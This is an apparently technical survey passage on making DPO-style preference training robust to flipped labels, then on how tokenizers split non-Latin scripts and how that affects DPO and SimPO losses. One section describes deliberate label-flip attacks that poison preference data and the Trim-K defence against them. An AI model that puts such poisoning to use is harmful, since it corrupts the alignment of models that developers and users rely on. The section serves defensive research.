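Sun and colleagues object that rDPO requires a known flip rate. None of these studies measures the rate in a real dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate ε is known. For HH-RLHF they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best reward accuracy on held-out pairs. Wang and colleagues tried a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%, and advise most users to use α-UDPO with a = 0.8. Nishimori and colleagues avoid the question for their own method.

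These settings worked, but they don't estimate how many labels are wrong. The 10% rate for HH-RLHF is well below the published noise figures of more than 25%. Choosing a setting by accuracy on noisy held-out labels is reasonable if the flips are random, because the better model still scores higher. But the differences between models shrink. With 25% of labels flipped, for example, true accuracies of 80% and 90% show up as 65% and 70%. Reward accuracy also predicts win rate poorly.

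A developer who can pay trusted annotators to relabel a random sample can estimate the flip rate directly. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from 400 pairs will usually be within 4 percentage points of it. The annotators need clear guidelines, or differences of opinion will inflate the estimate.

The cost of a wrong estimate depends on the method. Suppose the true flip rate is 30% and all careful annotators agree on the better answer. The averaging argument used for plain DPO then gives the margin at which training stops:

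| Assumed flip rate | Conservative DPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 30% | 0.32 | No limit | No limit |
| 40% | 0.16 | No limit, and the push never fades | No limit |

rDPO and UDPO still improve on plain DPO when the share of wrong labels is underestimated, but overestimating it is risky for rDPO. At an assumed 40%, rDPO's average push never drops below 0.5, the strength of the push from clean labels at the start of training, so the model would keep widening the margin between the two answers until something else stopped it. UDPO's push fades as the margin grows. A developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore prefer UDPO to rDPO and choose a high estimate over a low one, unless the strength of preferences matters.

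### When the flip rate is uneven

A single flip rate is also a poor fit when some labels are less reliable than others, as may happen in a dataset that mixes languages. Suppose half of the pairs have 10% flips and the other half have 30%. If rDPO uses the average of 20%, it overcorrects the pairs with 10% flips, whose margins never stop growing, and undercorrects the pairs with 30% flips, whose margins stop at 1.61. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticises conservative DPO and rDPO for applying one rate to every pair and proposes a separate flip probability for each.

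Wang and colleagues reply that one value of a is enough, provided it is large enough for the highest flip rate of any pair. In this example that would be 0.43, for the half with 30% flips. In their test with an average flip rate of 40% and more flips on close pairs, UDPO's win rate was 68.0%, compared with 63.7% for rDPO and 56.4% for plain DPO.

However, no value of a can correct for pairs on which most labels are wrong, as can happen when annotators habitually pick the shorter answer. These labels look the same as mostly correct labels for the opposite preference, so a more thorough correction would only make the model more confident in the worse answer.

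## Can training find and discount the wrong labels by itself?

Training can find and discount wrong labels to some extent. When 20% to 40% of labels are flipped at random, methods that look for suspect pairs lose much less performance than plain DPO. But they also discount many correct labels, and a good part of their advantage appears even without added flips.

Most methods that find wrong labels during training use the model's own rewards. Once a model has learned the general pattern in the data, it tends to give the higher reward to the answer marked as rejected when a pair's labels are swapped. The method can then drop the pair, reduce its influence or swap its labels back.

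### The model's own loss and margin

Dr. DPO (distributionally robust DPO), by Wu and colleagues (2025), makes the smallest change. Plain DPO averages the losses L of the B pairs in a batch. Dr. DPO combines them as

L_Dr = −β′ log[(1/B) Σ e^(−L/β′)]

where β′ sets how strongly it discounts pairs with high losses. Since e^(−L) equals σ(Δ), at β′ = 1 this multiplies each pair's usual weight by σ(Δ) and divides it by the batch average of σ(Δ). At a true margin of 2, the multiplier is 0.12 for a flipped label and 0.88 for a correct one. That exactly offsets the flipped label's sevenfold advantage under plain DPO, so the two push equally hard. Within a batch, Dr. DPO at this setting treats pairs exactly as the symmetric sigmoid loss does.

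Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, also remove suspect pairs. Their method works in rounds:

1. Train the model on a mixture of the DPO loss and the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss counts α times as much, with α = 14 in the main experiments.
2. Compute every pair's loss and drop the 20% of pairs with the highest losses.
3. For each dropped pair, have the model write several new answers to the prompt. Match each new answer with each of the two original answers, label the original as better, and add the match with the lowest loss to the data.
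4. Go back to step 1.

Step 3 keeps prompts that the filter would otherwise discard. It also relies on the model's new answers being worse than both originals, which becomes less likely as the model improves.

The table shows how strongly a pair influences training at different recorded margins. Well-learned pairs with flipped labels are again on the left. The Dr. DPO weights are shown before division by the batch average.

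| Method | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.257 | 0.585 | 0.996 | 0.396 | 0.009 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.002 |

ROPO's loss still has a margin ceiling, but a much higher one than plain DPO's. By the same averaging argument as for DPO, the ceiling rises from 1.39 to about 3.8 when 20% of labels are flipped, and from 0.41 to about 2.0 when 40% are.

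The sigmoid loss also filters out wrong labels better than the DPO loss. Liang and colleagues prove that the DPO loss separates wrong labels from correct ones only when the model is close to its final state. If 60% of people prefer the better answer and 30% of labels are flipped, the model's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values for the DPO loss, but only within 50 points for the sigmoid loss.

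In a test with Llama 2 7B on TL;DR, about 34% of the pairs in the highest-loss 20% had flipped labels when ranked by DPO loss, compared with 60% when ranked by ROPO loss. If 20% of all labels were flipped, a filter that discarded 20 of every hundred pairs and was right 60% of the time would remove 12 wrong labels and 8 correct ones. Of the remaining 80 labels, 8 would be wrong, so the flip rate would halve to 10%.

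The next table gives ROPO's lead over plain DPO in points of win rate, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model and data | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca Comparison | 5.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B, TL;DR | 16.0 | 21.0 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback | 8.4 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca Comparison | 4.8 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
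| Llama 2 7B, TL;DR | 22.0 | 35.6 | 44.0 |

ROPO's lead is larger at 40% flips than at 0% in all six rows, so the method resists noise. Liang and colleagues take the lead at 0% as a sign that the original labels contain many mistakes, but it could also come from ROPO's extra training. On TL;DR at 20% flips, they compare ROPO after three epochs with DPO after one, when DPO did best, and ROPO leads by 21 points with Mistral and 36 with Llama. After one epoch each, it led by 12 points with Mistral and 16 with Llama.

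The paper also calls filtering the most effective part of the method, but its results don't support this. With Mistral on UltraFeedback and 40% of the labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate 3.7 points above DPO's. Filtering added another 1.7 points, and adding the new answers then lowered it by 0.4.

### Softer corrections within a batch

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, keep every pair. They leave the labels alone for the first 30% of training, because early margins mean little. After that, they look in each batch for pairs with negative margins and use the loss

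(1 − w) L(Δ) + w L(−Δ)

This is the conservative DPO formula with a separate weight w for each pair. The weight is zero for most pairs and largest for those with the most negative margins, and its average over the batch is at most 0.3.

A further step, active from the start of training, limits extreme losses. It takes the loss that 70% of the batch falls below as a threshold and moves each higher loss part of the way down to it. Suppose three pairs in a batch of ten exceed the threshold, by amounts in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. At a cap strength of 0.2, the largest loss moves all the way to the threshold, and the other two move 60% and 40% of the way. The cap gets stronger when more margins in the batch are negative. (Statisticians call this kind of capping winsorizing, hence the w.)

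The researchers later renamed wDPO to CompassDPO and changed their explanation of it, but kept the same steps and main settings. They first described the method as correcting reversed labels and then capping ambiguous pairs. They now describe it as controlling the direction and size of each update, which is a safer explanation because a negative margin doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The later version also added tests of general ability and of needless refusals.

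This table shows how much Dr. DPO and CompassDPO improved on plain DPO when Liu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF for one epoch. All figures are in percentage points, and MD-Judge counted the unsafe answers.

| Flips added | Win rate, Dr. DPO | Win rate, CompassDPO | Fewer unsafe answers, Dr. DPO | Fewer unsafe answers, CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.2 | 15.7 | 40.1 | 44.1 |
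| 10% | 11.5 | 13.1 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| 20% | 11.7 | 13.4 | 41.7 | 47.4 |
| 30% | 11.1 | 13.3 | 37.1 | 47.0 |

These improvements are large but hardly depend on the number of added flips, so finding those flips can explain only a small part of the gains. Wrong labels already in the dataset may explain more, and so may better handling of correct but difficult pairs.

When Liu and colleagues tested the two steps separately, capping losses helped more than mixing in swapped labels. Without the delay before the label step, CompassDPO could do worse than plain DPO, because it "corrected" pairs that the model hadn't learned yet. The method takes almost no extra time. A run with Llama 3.2 3B took about 21.5 minutes with either CompassDPO or plain DPO.

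### Perplexity and a small clean sample

A model trained on noisy labels is a questionable judge of those same labels. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, proposed using a second model that starts from about 50 trusted pairs. Their signal is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so likely text has a low perplexity. For each pair they subtract the log-perplexity of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one, with the prompt included in both. A high difference makes the label suspect. The method, PerpCorrect, has five steps:

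1. Train the second model with DPO on the trusted pairs.
2. Compute the perplexity difference for every pair in the noisy dataset.
3. Fit two bell curves to these differences, one for correct labels and one for flipped labels, with their centres at equal distances on either side of zero. The relative size of the curves gives an estimate of the flip rate.
4. Add the most clear-cut pairs to the second model's training data, after swapping the labels of those that look flipped. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, with more pairs each time.
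5. Swap the labels of all pairs above the point where the two curves cross, and train the final model on the result.

Step 4 is necessary because the curves still overlap heavily with 50 pairs. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped. If the centre of each curve is one standard deviation from zero, swapping labels at the crossing point still leaves 11% of them wrong. At two standard deviations, 1.7% remain wrong. A developer can therefore use the overlap to estimate the remaining flip rate for rDPO.

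With Llama 2 7B and 10% to 40% of labels flipped, Kong and colleagues report that their method reaches higher reward accuracy than plain DPO, conservative DPO or rDPO. This result is stronger evidence that the method produces cleaner labels than that the trained model gives better answers. Still, 50 trusted pairs take little work to collect, and they give the method some information that doesn't come from the noisy labels.

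### A flip probability for each pair

Another way is to calculate how likely each label is to be wrong. If a share ε of labels is flipped and the model's margin on the recorded pair is Δ, Bayes' rule gives the probability q that this label is one of them:

q = ε σ(−Δ) / [(1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)]

At ε = 0.2, q is 3% for a recorded margin of 2, 65% for −2 and 93% for −4.

RE-PO (ICLR 2026) estimates label reliability by expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for data with unobserved variables. In its simplest form, the procedure starts with a guess at ε and calculates q for every pair. It then trains the model on (1 − q) L(Δ) + q L(−Δ), replaces ε with the average of q, and repeats these steps with the new ε.

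If ε stays fixed, the training step is the same as in Wang and colleagues' UDPO. For example, at a recorded margin of −2 and ε = 0.2, both methods give the pair a weight of 0.23. Expectation-maximisation also estimates ε from the data, so the developer doesn't have to supply it. The estimate can go wrong if the model memorises flipped pairs. Once it has memorised one, the recorded margin is positive, q is close to zero, and the procedure treats the wrong label as reliable.

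*When Human Preferences Flip*, published at AAAI 2026, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. It models annotation as a true preference followed by a possible flip, and predicts the flip from features of the pair. Training alternates between updating the language model and the flip model.

Estimating a separate flip rate ε for each kind of pair suits annotators who make more mistakes on some kinds than on others. But the data alone can't distinguish mostly wrong labels from mostly correct labels for the opposite preference, because the probability of a given label, (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), stays the same if ε becomes 1 − ε and the reward difference Δ changes sign. Distinguishing them requires either an outside assumption, such as a flip rate below one half for every kind of pair, or a set of trusted labels.

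### Weights for single tokens

Some words in an answer can still be useful for training when its label is wrong. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each token position its own weight. Minimising a bound on how far noise moves the average gradient gives low weights to positions where a flip is likely and the gradient is large. Flip probability and gradient size are impractical to measure during training, so PORT uses a substitute.

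It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability that the model gives them, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each position t it compares the rank F of the rejected answer's token with that of the chosen answer's token, and sets

weight = γ exp(−ρ (F_rejected − F_chosen)), with γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3

The weight multiplies that position's contribution to Δ. A position counts for less when the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected token than to the chosen one.

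The substitute correlates only loosely with the quantity it replaces. The correlation was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, so the substitute accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It also compares the tenth tokens of the two answers, although their content may be quite different by then.

Zhu and colleagues' main test used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and answers, with 30% of labels flipped. PORT raised Llama 2 7B's win rate from plain DPO's 56.8% to 67.6%, and Qwen3 4B's from 46.3% to 53.6%. SamS, which selects training pairs as it goes, reached 64.8% and 53.8%. On HH-RLHF, the results at different flip rates were:

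| Method | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 59.3% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| SamS | 65.9% | 65.8% | 60.1% |
| PORT | 68.5% | 67.6% | 65.9% |

Between 20% and 40% flips, plain DPO lost 5.9 points and PORT only 2.6. (At 30% flips, plain DPO and PORT have exactly the same win rates on HH-RLHF as Llama has on AlpacaFarm, which is odd for two different datasets.)

It is less clear that the gain comes from spotting suspect tokens. Since the ranks lie between 0 and 1, PORT's weights can only range from 1.11 to 2.02, so PORT never gives a position less weight than ordinary DPO does. On average, it enlarges the margin by roughly half, much as a higher β would. Plain DPO with β raised by half would be a useful comparison.

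Zhu and colleagues also work out that, with uniform flips, down-weighting helps only when the flip rate ε exceeds the average of σ(−Δ) over correctly labelled pairs, where Δ is the margin. At the start of training that average is 0.5, so the condition fails and down-weighting removes more good signal than noise. At ε = 0.2, the condition starts to hold when the typical margin reaches 1.39. This gives a theoretical reason, in addition to the experimental one, for CompassDPO to delay down-weighting.

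### Trimming pairs against deliberate flips

An attacker can flip preference labels in ways that don't look suspicious. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) therefore removes the pairs that would do the most damage if their labels had been flipped, without trying to identify which ones were.

Their theory covers simple models that score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. The pair's gradient is −βσ(−Δ)v with the recorded label and βσ(Δ)v with the labels swapped. Since σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) add up to 1, a flip changes the gradient by βv at every stage of training. The size of that change doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so a defender can compute it before training without relying on the labels.

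The developer sets K, the largest number of flipped labels to defend against. Trim-K ranks the pairs by the length of βv, deletes the top K and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those K pairs but gives them less weight, with the highest-ranked pairs weighted least.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit answers, with 48,000 labels (30%) flipped. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match, to measure how far the attacked model's preferences were from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs that Trim-K removes, the divergence was 0.155 for plain DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. The benefit was much smaller against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target. With the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, the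 divergence was 0.118 for Trim-K and 0.130 for DPO.

Trim-K's main experiments used simple scoring functions trained on sentence embeddings rather than language models, so the method remains largely unproven for real DPO. Its guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flipped labels, and a cautious K of 30% means discarding 30% of the data. If an attacker swaps 20 labels about spoiled food in a set of 1,000, Trim-K with K = 20 may well delete 20 unrelated pairs. The method limits how far such an attack can move the model overall, but it doesn't protect any one subject.

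### When an AI teacher disagrees with people

The nrDPO method gets its signal from external AI teachers, which relabel human preference pairs. The teachers reversed about 50% of the human labels, but random mistakes in the human labels are an unlikely explanation for such a high rate.

Suppose people and teachers both try to record the same true preference, and make independent mistakes at rates h and t. They disagree with probability

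h(1 − t) + t(1 − h)

This equals one half only if h or t is one half, meaning that either the people or the teachers are guessing. If people were wrong 30% of the time and the teachers 15%, they would disagree on only 36% of pairs.

Disagreement on half of the pairs is easier to explain if most of the disputed pairs were close calls, or if the teachers applied a different standard, such as putting caution ahead of helpfulness. Relabelling would then replace one group's preferences with another's, and the trained model might match the teachers' preferences better and the original annotators' worse. To check, a developer can ask people to judge a sample of the disputed pairs without seeing either label. If they nearly always agree with the teachers, the human labels were probably wrong. If they split evenly, there was probably little noise to remove.

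### Hard pairs look like wrong ones

The margin on a pair depends largely on what the model has learned from other pairs. If a correct label contradicts what the model has learned, the pair looks the same as a mislabelled one.

Suppose most pairs in a dataset reward answers that offer a solution over answers that say no. The model then learns to favour "Yes, boil it first." and gives the correctly labelled milk pair a margin of −2. At ε = 0.2, Bayes' rule gives a 65% chance that the label is wrong. Plain DPO would give the pair a weight of 0.88 and soon correct the model. UDPO would give it 0.23, Dr. DPO about 0.1 before its batch adjustment, and ROPO's filter might delete it. The calculation is unreliable here because it depends on the model's margin, which is wrong. Correcting that margin requires pairs like this one, which are exceptions to the pattern.

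Several of the experiments show this confusion. Four in ten of the pairs with the highest losses under ROPO had correct labels. When Liu and colleagues deleted high-loss pairs from the update instead of capping them, the model became slightly safer but scored lower on general knowledge and conversation, and refused more harmless requests. In a small test by Zhu and colleagues, plain DPO learned pairs that were ambiguous to the starting model as fast as pairs it already ranked clearly, while PORT learned the ambiguous ones much more slowly. Zhu and colleagues count this as a success because ambiguous pairs are more likely to be mislabelled, but it also means that the model learns less from the pairs it most needs help with.

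Random flips make these methods look better than they would on real data, because easy pairs are flipped as often as hard ones and a flipped easy pair is simple to spot. When Zhu and colleagues kept the noise level at 40% but concentrated the errors on close pairs, PORT's lead over plain DPO fell from 12.5 points to 9.0. A consistent bias is worse still, because where most labels in a group of pairs are wrong, the few correct ones look like the errors. This probably explains why Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO on flips that favoured shorter answers. Any small group of pairs that differs from the rest of the dataset, such as those in a minority language, similarly risks having its correct labels discounted.

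### The cost on clean data

Protection against noise can also reduce performance when there is little noise. DPO-PRO, for example, assumes that the true preference probability may differ somewhat from the recorded one and trains the model for the worst case. If the labels are accurate, that case doesn't arise, and the caution can only keep the model from fully learning a correct preference.

ROPO's component tests give an idea of the size of the trade-off. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, its loss and filter together scored 1.2 points below plain DPO with no added flips and 5.4 points above it with 40%. The new answers from step 3 then turned the small deficit into a lead of 0.5. (The clean-data figure for plain DPO is the published score of another team's model, Zephyr 7B β, so a difference of about a point isn't reliable.)

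A developer can avoid much of this loss by using the signal to choose which labels to check rather than which to discard. If 20% of all labels are wrong but 60% of the flagged ones are, checking 100 flagged pairs finds about 60 mistakes, compared with about 20 in 100 random pairs. The other 40 or so flagged labels, which are correct, stay in the training data at full weight, including those on hard pairs.

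## How do tokenizers treat non-Latin scripts, and how does that reach the preference loss?

Most tokenizers split text in non-Latin scripts into more tokens than the equivalent English text. The difference is now small for some widely used languages but still very large for others. Using more tokens doesn't by itself change the DPO loss, because DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, but it does affect the loss if a method divides by the number of tokens or a length limit cuts off the end of an answer.

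### Token counts by language

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) ran 14 widely used tokenizers on translations of the same sentences. The table's third column gives fertility (tokens per word) for GPT-4o's tokenizer. The other columns show how many tokens a sentence takes for each token in its English version.

| Language | Script | Tokens per word, GPT-4o | Relative to English, GPT-2 | Qwen3 | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 |
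|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Italian | Latin | 1.71 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Turkish | Latin | 2.33 | 2.45 | 1.63 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | Chinese characters | 1.44 | 3.21 | 1.02 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| Persian | Arabic | 1.93 | 5.35 | 2.63 | 1.55 | 1.45 |

Turkish has the highest fertility (tokens per word) for GPT-4o. But Turkish packs a lot of meaning into each word, so its sentences have fewer words and take slightly fewer tokens than the same sentences in Italian. Tokens per sentence is a more useful measure for preference training, because the loss depends on how many tokens the same answer takes in each language.

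Persian sentences take more than five times as many tokens as English ones with GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer, and about one and a half times as many with GPT-4o's. A tokenizer can also be efficient for one non-Latin script and not another. Qwen3's uses almost no more tokens for Chinese than for English, but 2.6 times as many for Persian.

Older figures for Hindi are also out of date. Gubler (2026) found in *Tokka-Bench* that GPT-2's tokenizer splits the average Hindi word into 7.5 tokens. Gemma 3's tokenizer fits 5.5 times as many bytes of Hindi into each token as GPT-2's, which works out at about 1.4 tokens per word. That is close to the 1.3 that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses for English. However, Gubler warns against comparing such figures between languages. The benchmark counts tokens per character for Thai and Chinese, because these scripts don't put spaces between words, so Gemma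 3's 0.37 for Thai can't be compared with the 1.3 for English.

Scripts with little text online need many more tokens per word. In *The African Language Tax*, a 2026 comparison of 11 tokenizers, GPT-4o's tokenizer used 1.22 tokens per word for English and 2.29 for the median African language. N'Ko, an alphabet for the Manding languages of West Africa, took 10.87 with the same tokenizer and at least 8.7 with every tokenizer tested. Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script, took 6 to 10 tokens per word with most tokenizers but only 2.8 with Gemma 4's. The paper attributes this lower count to Gemma 4's large vocabulary, which covers Ethiopic well. High token counts are therefore avoidable for Ethiopic.

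Text length doesn't explain the extra tokens either. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compares translations of the same passages and finds that nearly all languages use 0.9 to 1.3 times as many characters as English. Non-Latin scripts still need disproportionately many tokens in two recent small models, Tiny-Aya Global and Qwen3.5-4B, although several languages have improved since Qwen3-30B-A3B.

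Newer tokenizers can produce more tokens than older ones, and Latin-script languages can fare worse than non-Latin ones. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 and later models use a tokenizer that produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier Claude models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 needs on average 50% more tokens than the median model across the 24 official languages of the European Union. The excess is 11% for Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, and 92% for German.

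Because a tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, improving it for some languages tends to make it worse for others. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. It needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has the same vocabulary size, in 161 of the 204 languages, but 21% more in German, 15% more in Russian and 11% more in Chinese. Merging across spaces also does little for scripts that have no spaces between words. Khmer needed 15% more tokens than with the same team's previous version, which used the multi-word part of the vocabulary for pieces of words instead.

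### One splitting rule halved the count for Hindi

In Land and Arnett's multilingual tokenizer, replacing GPT-4's splitting rule with GPT-4o's cut the number of tokens in Hindi text by about a third. When they trained tokenizers on Hindi alone, the same change cut the count by half.

| Language | Tokens per character, single-language tokenizer, GPT-4 rule | GPT-4o rule | Change | Change in the multilingual tokenizer |
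|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.484 | 0.239 | −51% | −36% |
| Punjabi | 0.496 | 0.239 | −52% | −18% |
| Thai | 0.322 | 0.205 | −36% | −26% |
| Chinese | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0% | 0% |
| English | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0% | 0% |

The halving is the best case, because each single-language tokenizer had 64,000 tokens for its language and Land and Arnett tested it on the same 300 megabytes of text it was trained on. In the multilingual tokenizer, many languages shared 256,000 merges, and the test text was new. A better rule allows longer Punjabi tokens, but BPE creates them only if they are frequent enough in the whole training sample. This probably explains why Punjabi gained much less in the multilingual tokenizer.

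Byte-level BPE can also produce tokens that end partway through a character. In one of the Thai tokenizers, 42,831 tokens mixed whole characters with fragments of others. This happened because an early merge joined common characters to the first two bytes of the next character, and later merges built on it. Land and Arnett found 874 such tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Forbidding these merges nearly always slightly reduced the number of tokens needed to encode the text.

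The experiment shows that a small change in tokenizer design can greatly reduce the number of tokens needed for Hindi text. It doesn't show that a model would then write better Hindi, because no language models were trained with these tokenizers.

### Do extra tokens make a model worse?

To measure a tokenizer's effect, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 such models, each with about a billion parameters, on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian. They tested the models on 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, in all five languages, both in normal form and with changes like typing errors or missing accents. They found no significant correlation between token counts and results on this benchmark.

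In Persian, the number of tokens per word was only weakly connected to accuracy. Five of the tokenizers used more than four tokens per Persian word, and the models trained with them answered 77.2% of the unaltered Persian questions correctly on average. The other nine used fewer than 2.5 tokens per word, and their models averaged 78.7%, a difference of less than one question in 40. TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer, used more than nine times as many tokens for a Persian sentence as for an English one. Its model had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions across all subjects and languages, at 76% against an average of 84%, but its accuracy fell the least when the text was altered.

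The test probably understates the effect of tokenization, because the researchers chose questions that most of the models could answer. On standard benchmarks, models with larger vocabularies tended to do better. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which came to 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. A language that needs more tokens for the same text therefore gets less training text from the same token budget, which can lower performance even if the model handles short tokens well.

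Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment. They trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. The main comparison used 31 languages in 11 writing systems and kept the architecture, training data and token budget fixed. They measured bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ token probabilities) / (number of bytes in the original text)

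A lower score means better prediction. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so the measure allows a fair comparison between tokenizers on the same text. It is less suited to comparing languages, because scripts differ in bytes per character.

The choice of tokenizer changed every language's score by more than the random variation between training runs. Languages with a smaller share of the training data tended to vary more across tokenizers, with a correlation of −0.52. Chinese was the main exception, with the sixth-largest share but the widest variation in bits per byte. When variation was measured per sentence instead, Bengali and Tamil, the two languages with the least data, varied more than Chinese. The amount of data also tended to differ by script, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

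Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training sample made its score worse in all 31 cases, but giving a larger share of the sample to the languages with the least data also made their scores worse. When Meister and colleagues gave these languages the largest shares, Tamil, which received the most, got worse by 0.267 bits per byte. For comparison, the standard deviation across the 54 tokenizers was 0.062 for Chinese, the language that varied most. Giving all the non-English languages equal shares also worsened the average bits per byte of the 15 languages that otherwise had the smallest shares, in all five tokenizer designs tested.

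They suspect that the models had too little text to learn the new tokens. A tokenizer can learn a long Tamil token from its own sample, but if that token appears only a few times in the model's training data, the model learns little about how to use it. Repetition made this worse, since the models in the main experiments went through the data two to three times. When no document appeared twice, Tamil's loss was about half as large, and languages with less data no longer tended to lose more. Extra tokenizer data for a language with little text may therefore help in other settings, but developers should test whether it does.

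Within a language, tokenizers that compressed text into fewer tokens generally gave better scores, but they also let the model see more text during training. After Meister and colleagues adjusted for this, compression was a significant predictor of scores in only one of four versions of the adjustment. Much of the apparent benefit of compression may therefore come from the extra training text.

Phonetic spelling gives another reason not to assume that fewer tokens mean a better model. In *Phonemes to the Rescue*, Miletić, Kallini and Shutova (2026) trained matched tokenizers on ordinary spelling and on the International Phonetic Alphabet, for 24 languages in 14 scripts. The phonetic tokenizers compressed text better, especially in non-Latin scripts, but the paper claims only that small GPT-2 models trained with them did no worse on two language-understanding tests.

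*The Script Tax* (Dixit and Dixit, 2026) compares the same sentences in two spelling systems on two older models, mBERT and XLM-R. One spelling took about 6.8 tokens per word and the other about 2.2. Text in the first spelling ran 16.5 times slower and required 20% more bits per character with mBERT and 47% more with XLM-R.

These numbers should be read with caution. Converting a text to the other spelling and back gave a character error rate of 31%, which suggests that the two versions were not equivalent, though Dixit and Dixit take it as evidence that conversion errors don't dominate the result. The slowdown is also larger than their explanation allows. If computation grows with the square of the length, about three times as many tokens should make a model only roughly ten times slower. Even with the better spelling, mBERT needed 8.06 bits per character, which is about as bad as guessing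 at random among 256 symbols. Both models fill in hidden words rather than write answers, so the result is weak evidence about current chat models.

### Why DPO doesn't care how finely a text is cut

None of these experiments included preference training, so the effect on a preference loss has to be inferred from its formula, which adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. Suppose one tokenizer treats दूध ("milk") as a single token and a model gives it a probability of 1/8, which is a log-probability of −2.08. If another tokenizer cuts the word into three tokens and a model gives each a probability of 1/2, each log-probability is −0.69 and the sum is again −2.08.

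If the trained model and the reference model both give the word the same probability as before, its contribution to the reward margin Δ stays the same. Multiplying the number of tokens by three doesn't multiply the margin by three or divide it by three. (There is a small complication: a model could in principle write the same word with a different set of tokens, and the sum covers only one of them.)

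This isn't as artificial as it sounds, because many of the extra tokens are easy to predict. In UTF-8, the nine bytes of दूध are

E0 A4 A6, E0 A5 82, E0 A4 A7

Every Devanagari character starts with the byte E0, followed by A4 or A5. In the middle of a Hindi word, even a model that reads single bytes can predict the first byte of the next character almost perfectly. The trained model and the reference model both give that byte a probability near 1, so the log of the ratio of these probabilities is near 0 and adds almost nothing to Δ. The byte also has little influence on training, because the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is its probability, and this is close to 0.

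If training shifts every token by the same amount, longer answers have a larger margin. Log-probabilities based on the natural logarithm are measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other. If training has opened an average gap of 0.12 nats per token between the chosen and the rejected answer, relative to the reference model, and β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 100 × 0.12 = 1.2 for answers of 100 tokens and 3.6 for answers of 300 tokens.

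The pair's weight in training, σ(−Δ), is 0.23 at the smaller margin and 0.03 at the larger one. On this assumption, DPO would fit the finely split pair sooner and then mostly stop training on it. Real text probably lies between the two cases. Splitting a word adds some tokens that affect the margin and some that are nearly certain, in a proportion that depends on the tokenizer and on how well the model predicts text in that language.

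### SimPO divides by length

SimPO, which Yu Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, does depend directly on the number of tokens. It drops the reference model and scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, so that an answer's score doesn't depend simply on how long it is. For one pair the loss is

L = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y_w| and |y_l| are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers, and γ is a target margin, the same for every pair.

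Suppose two answers have 100 tokens each, and the chosen one is 12 nats more likely than the rejected one. With β = 2, SimPO's margin is 2 × 12 / 100 = 0.24. If a different tokenizer cuts each answer into 300 tokens and their probabilities stay the same, the margin falls to 0.08, much further from the target.

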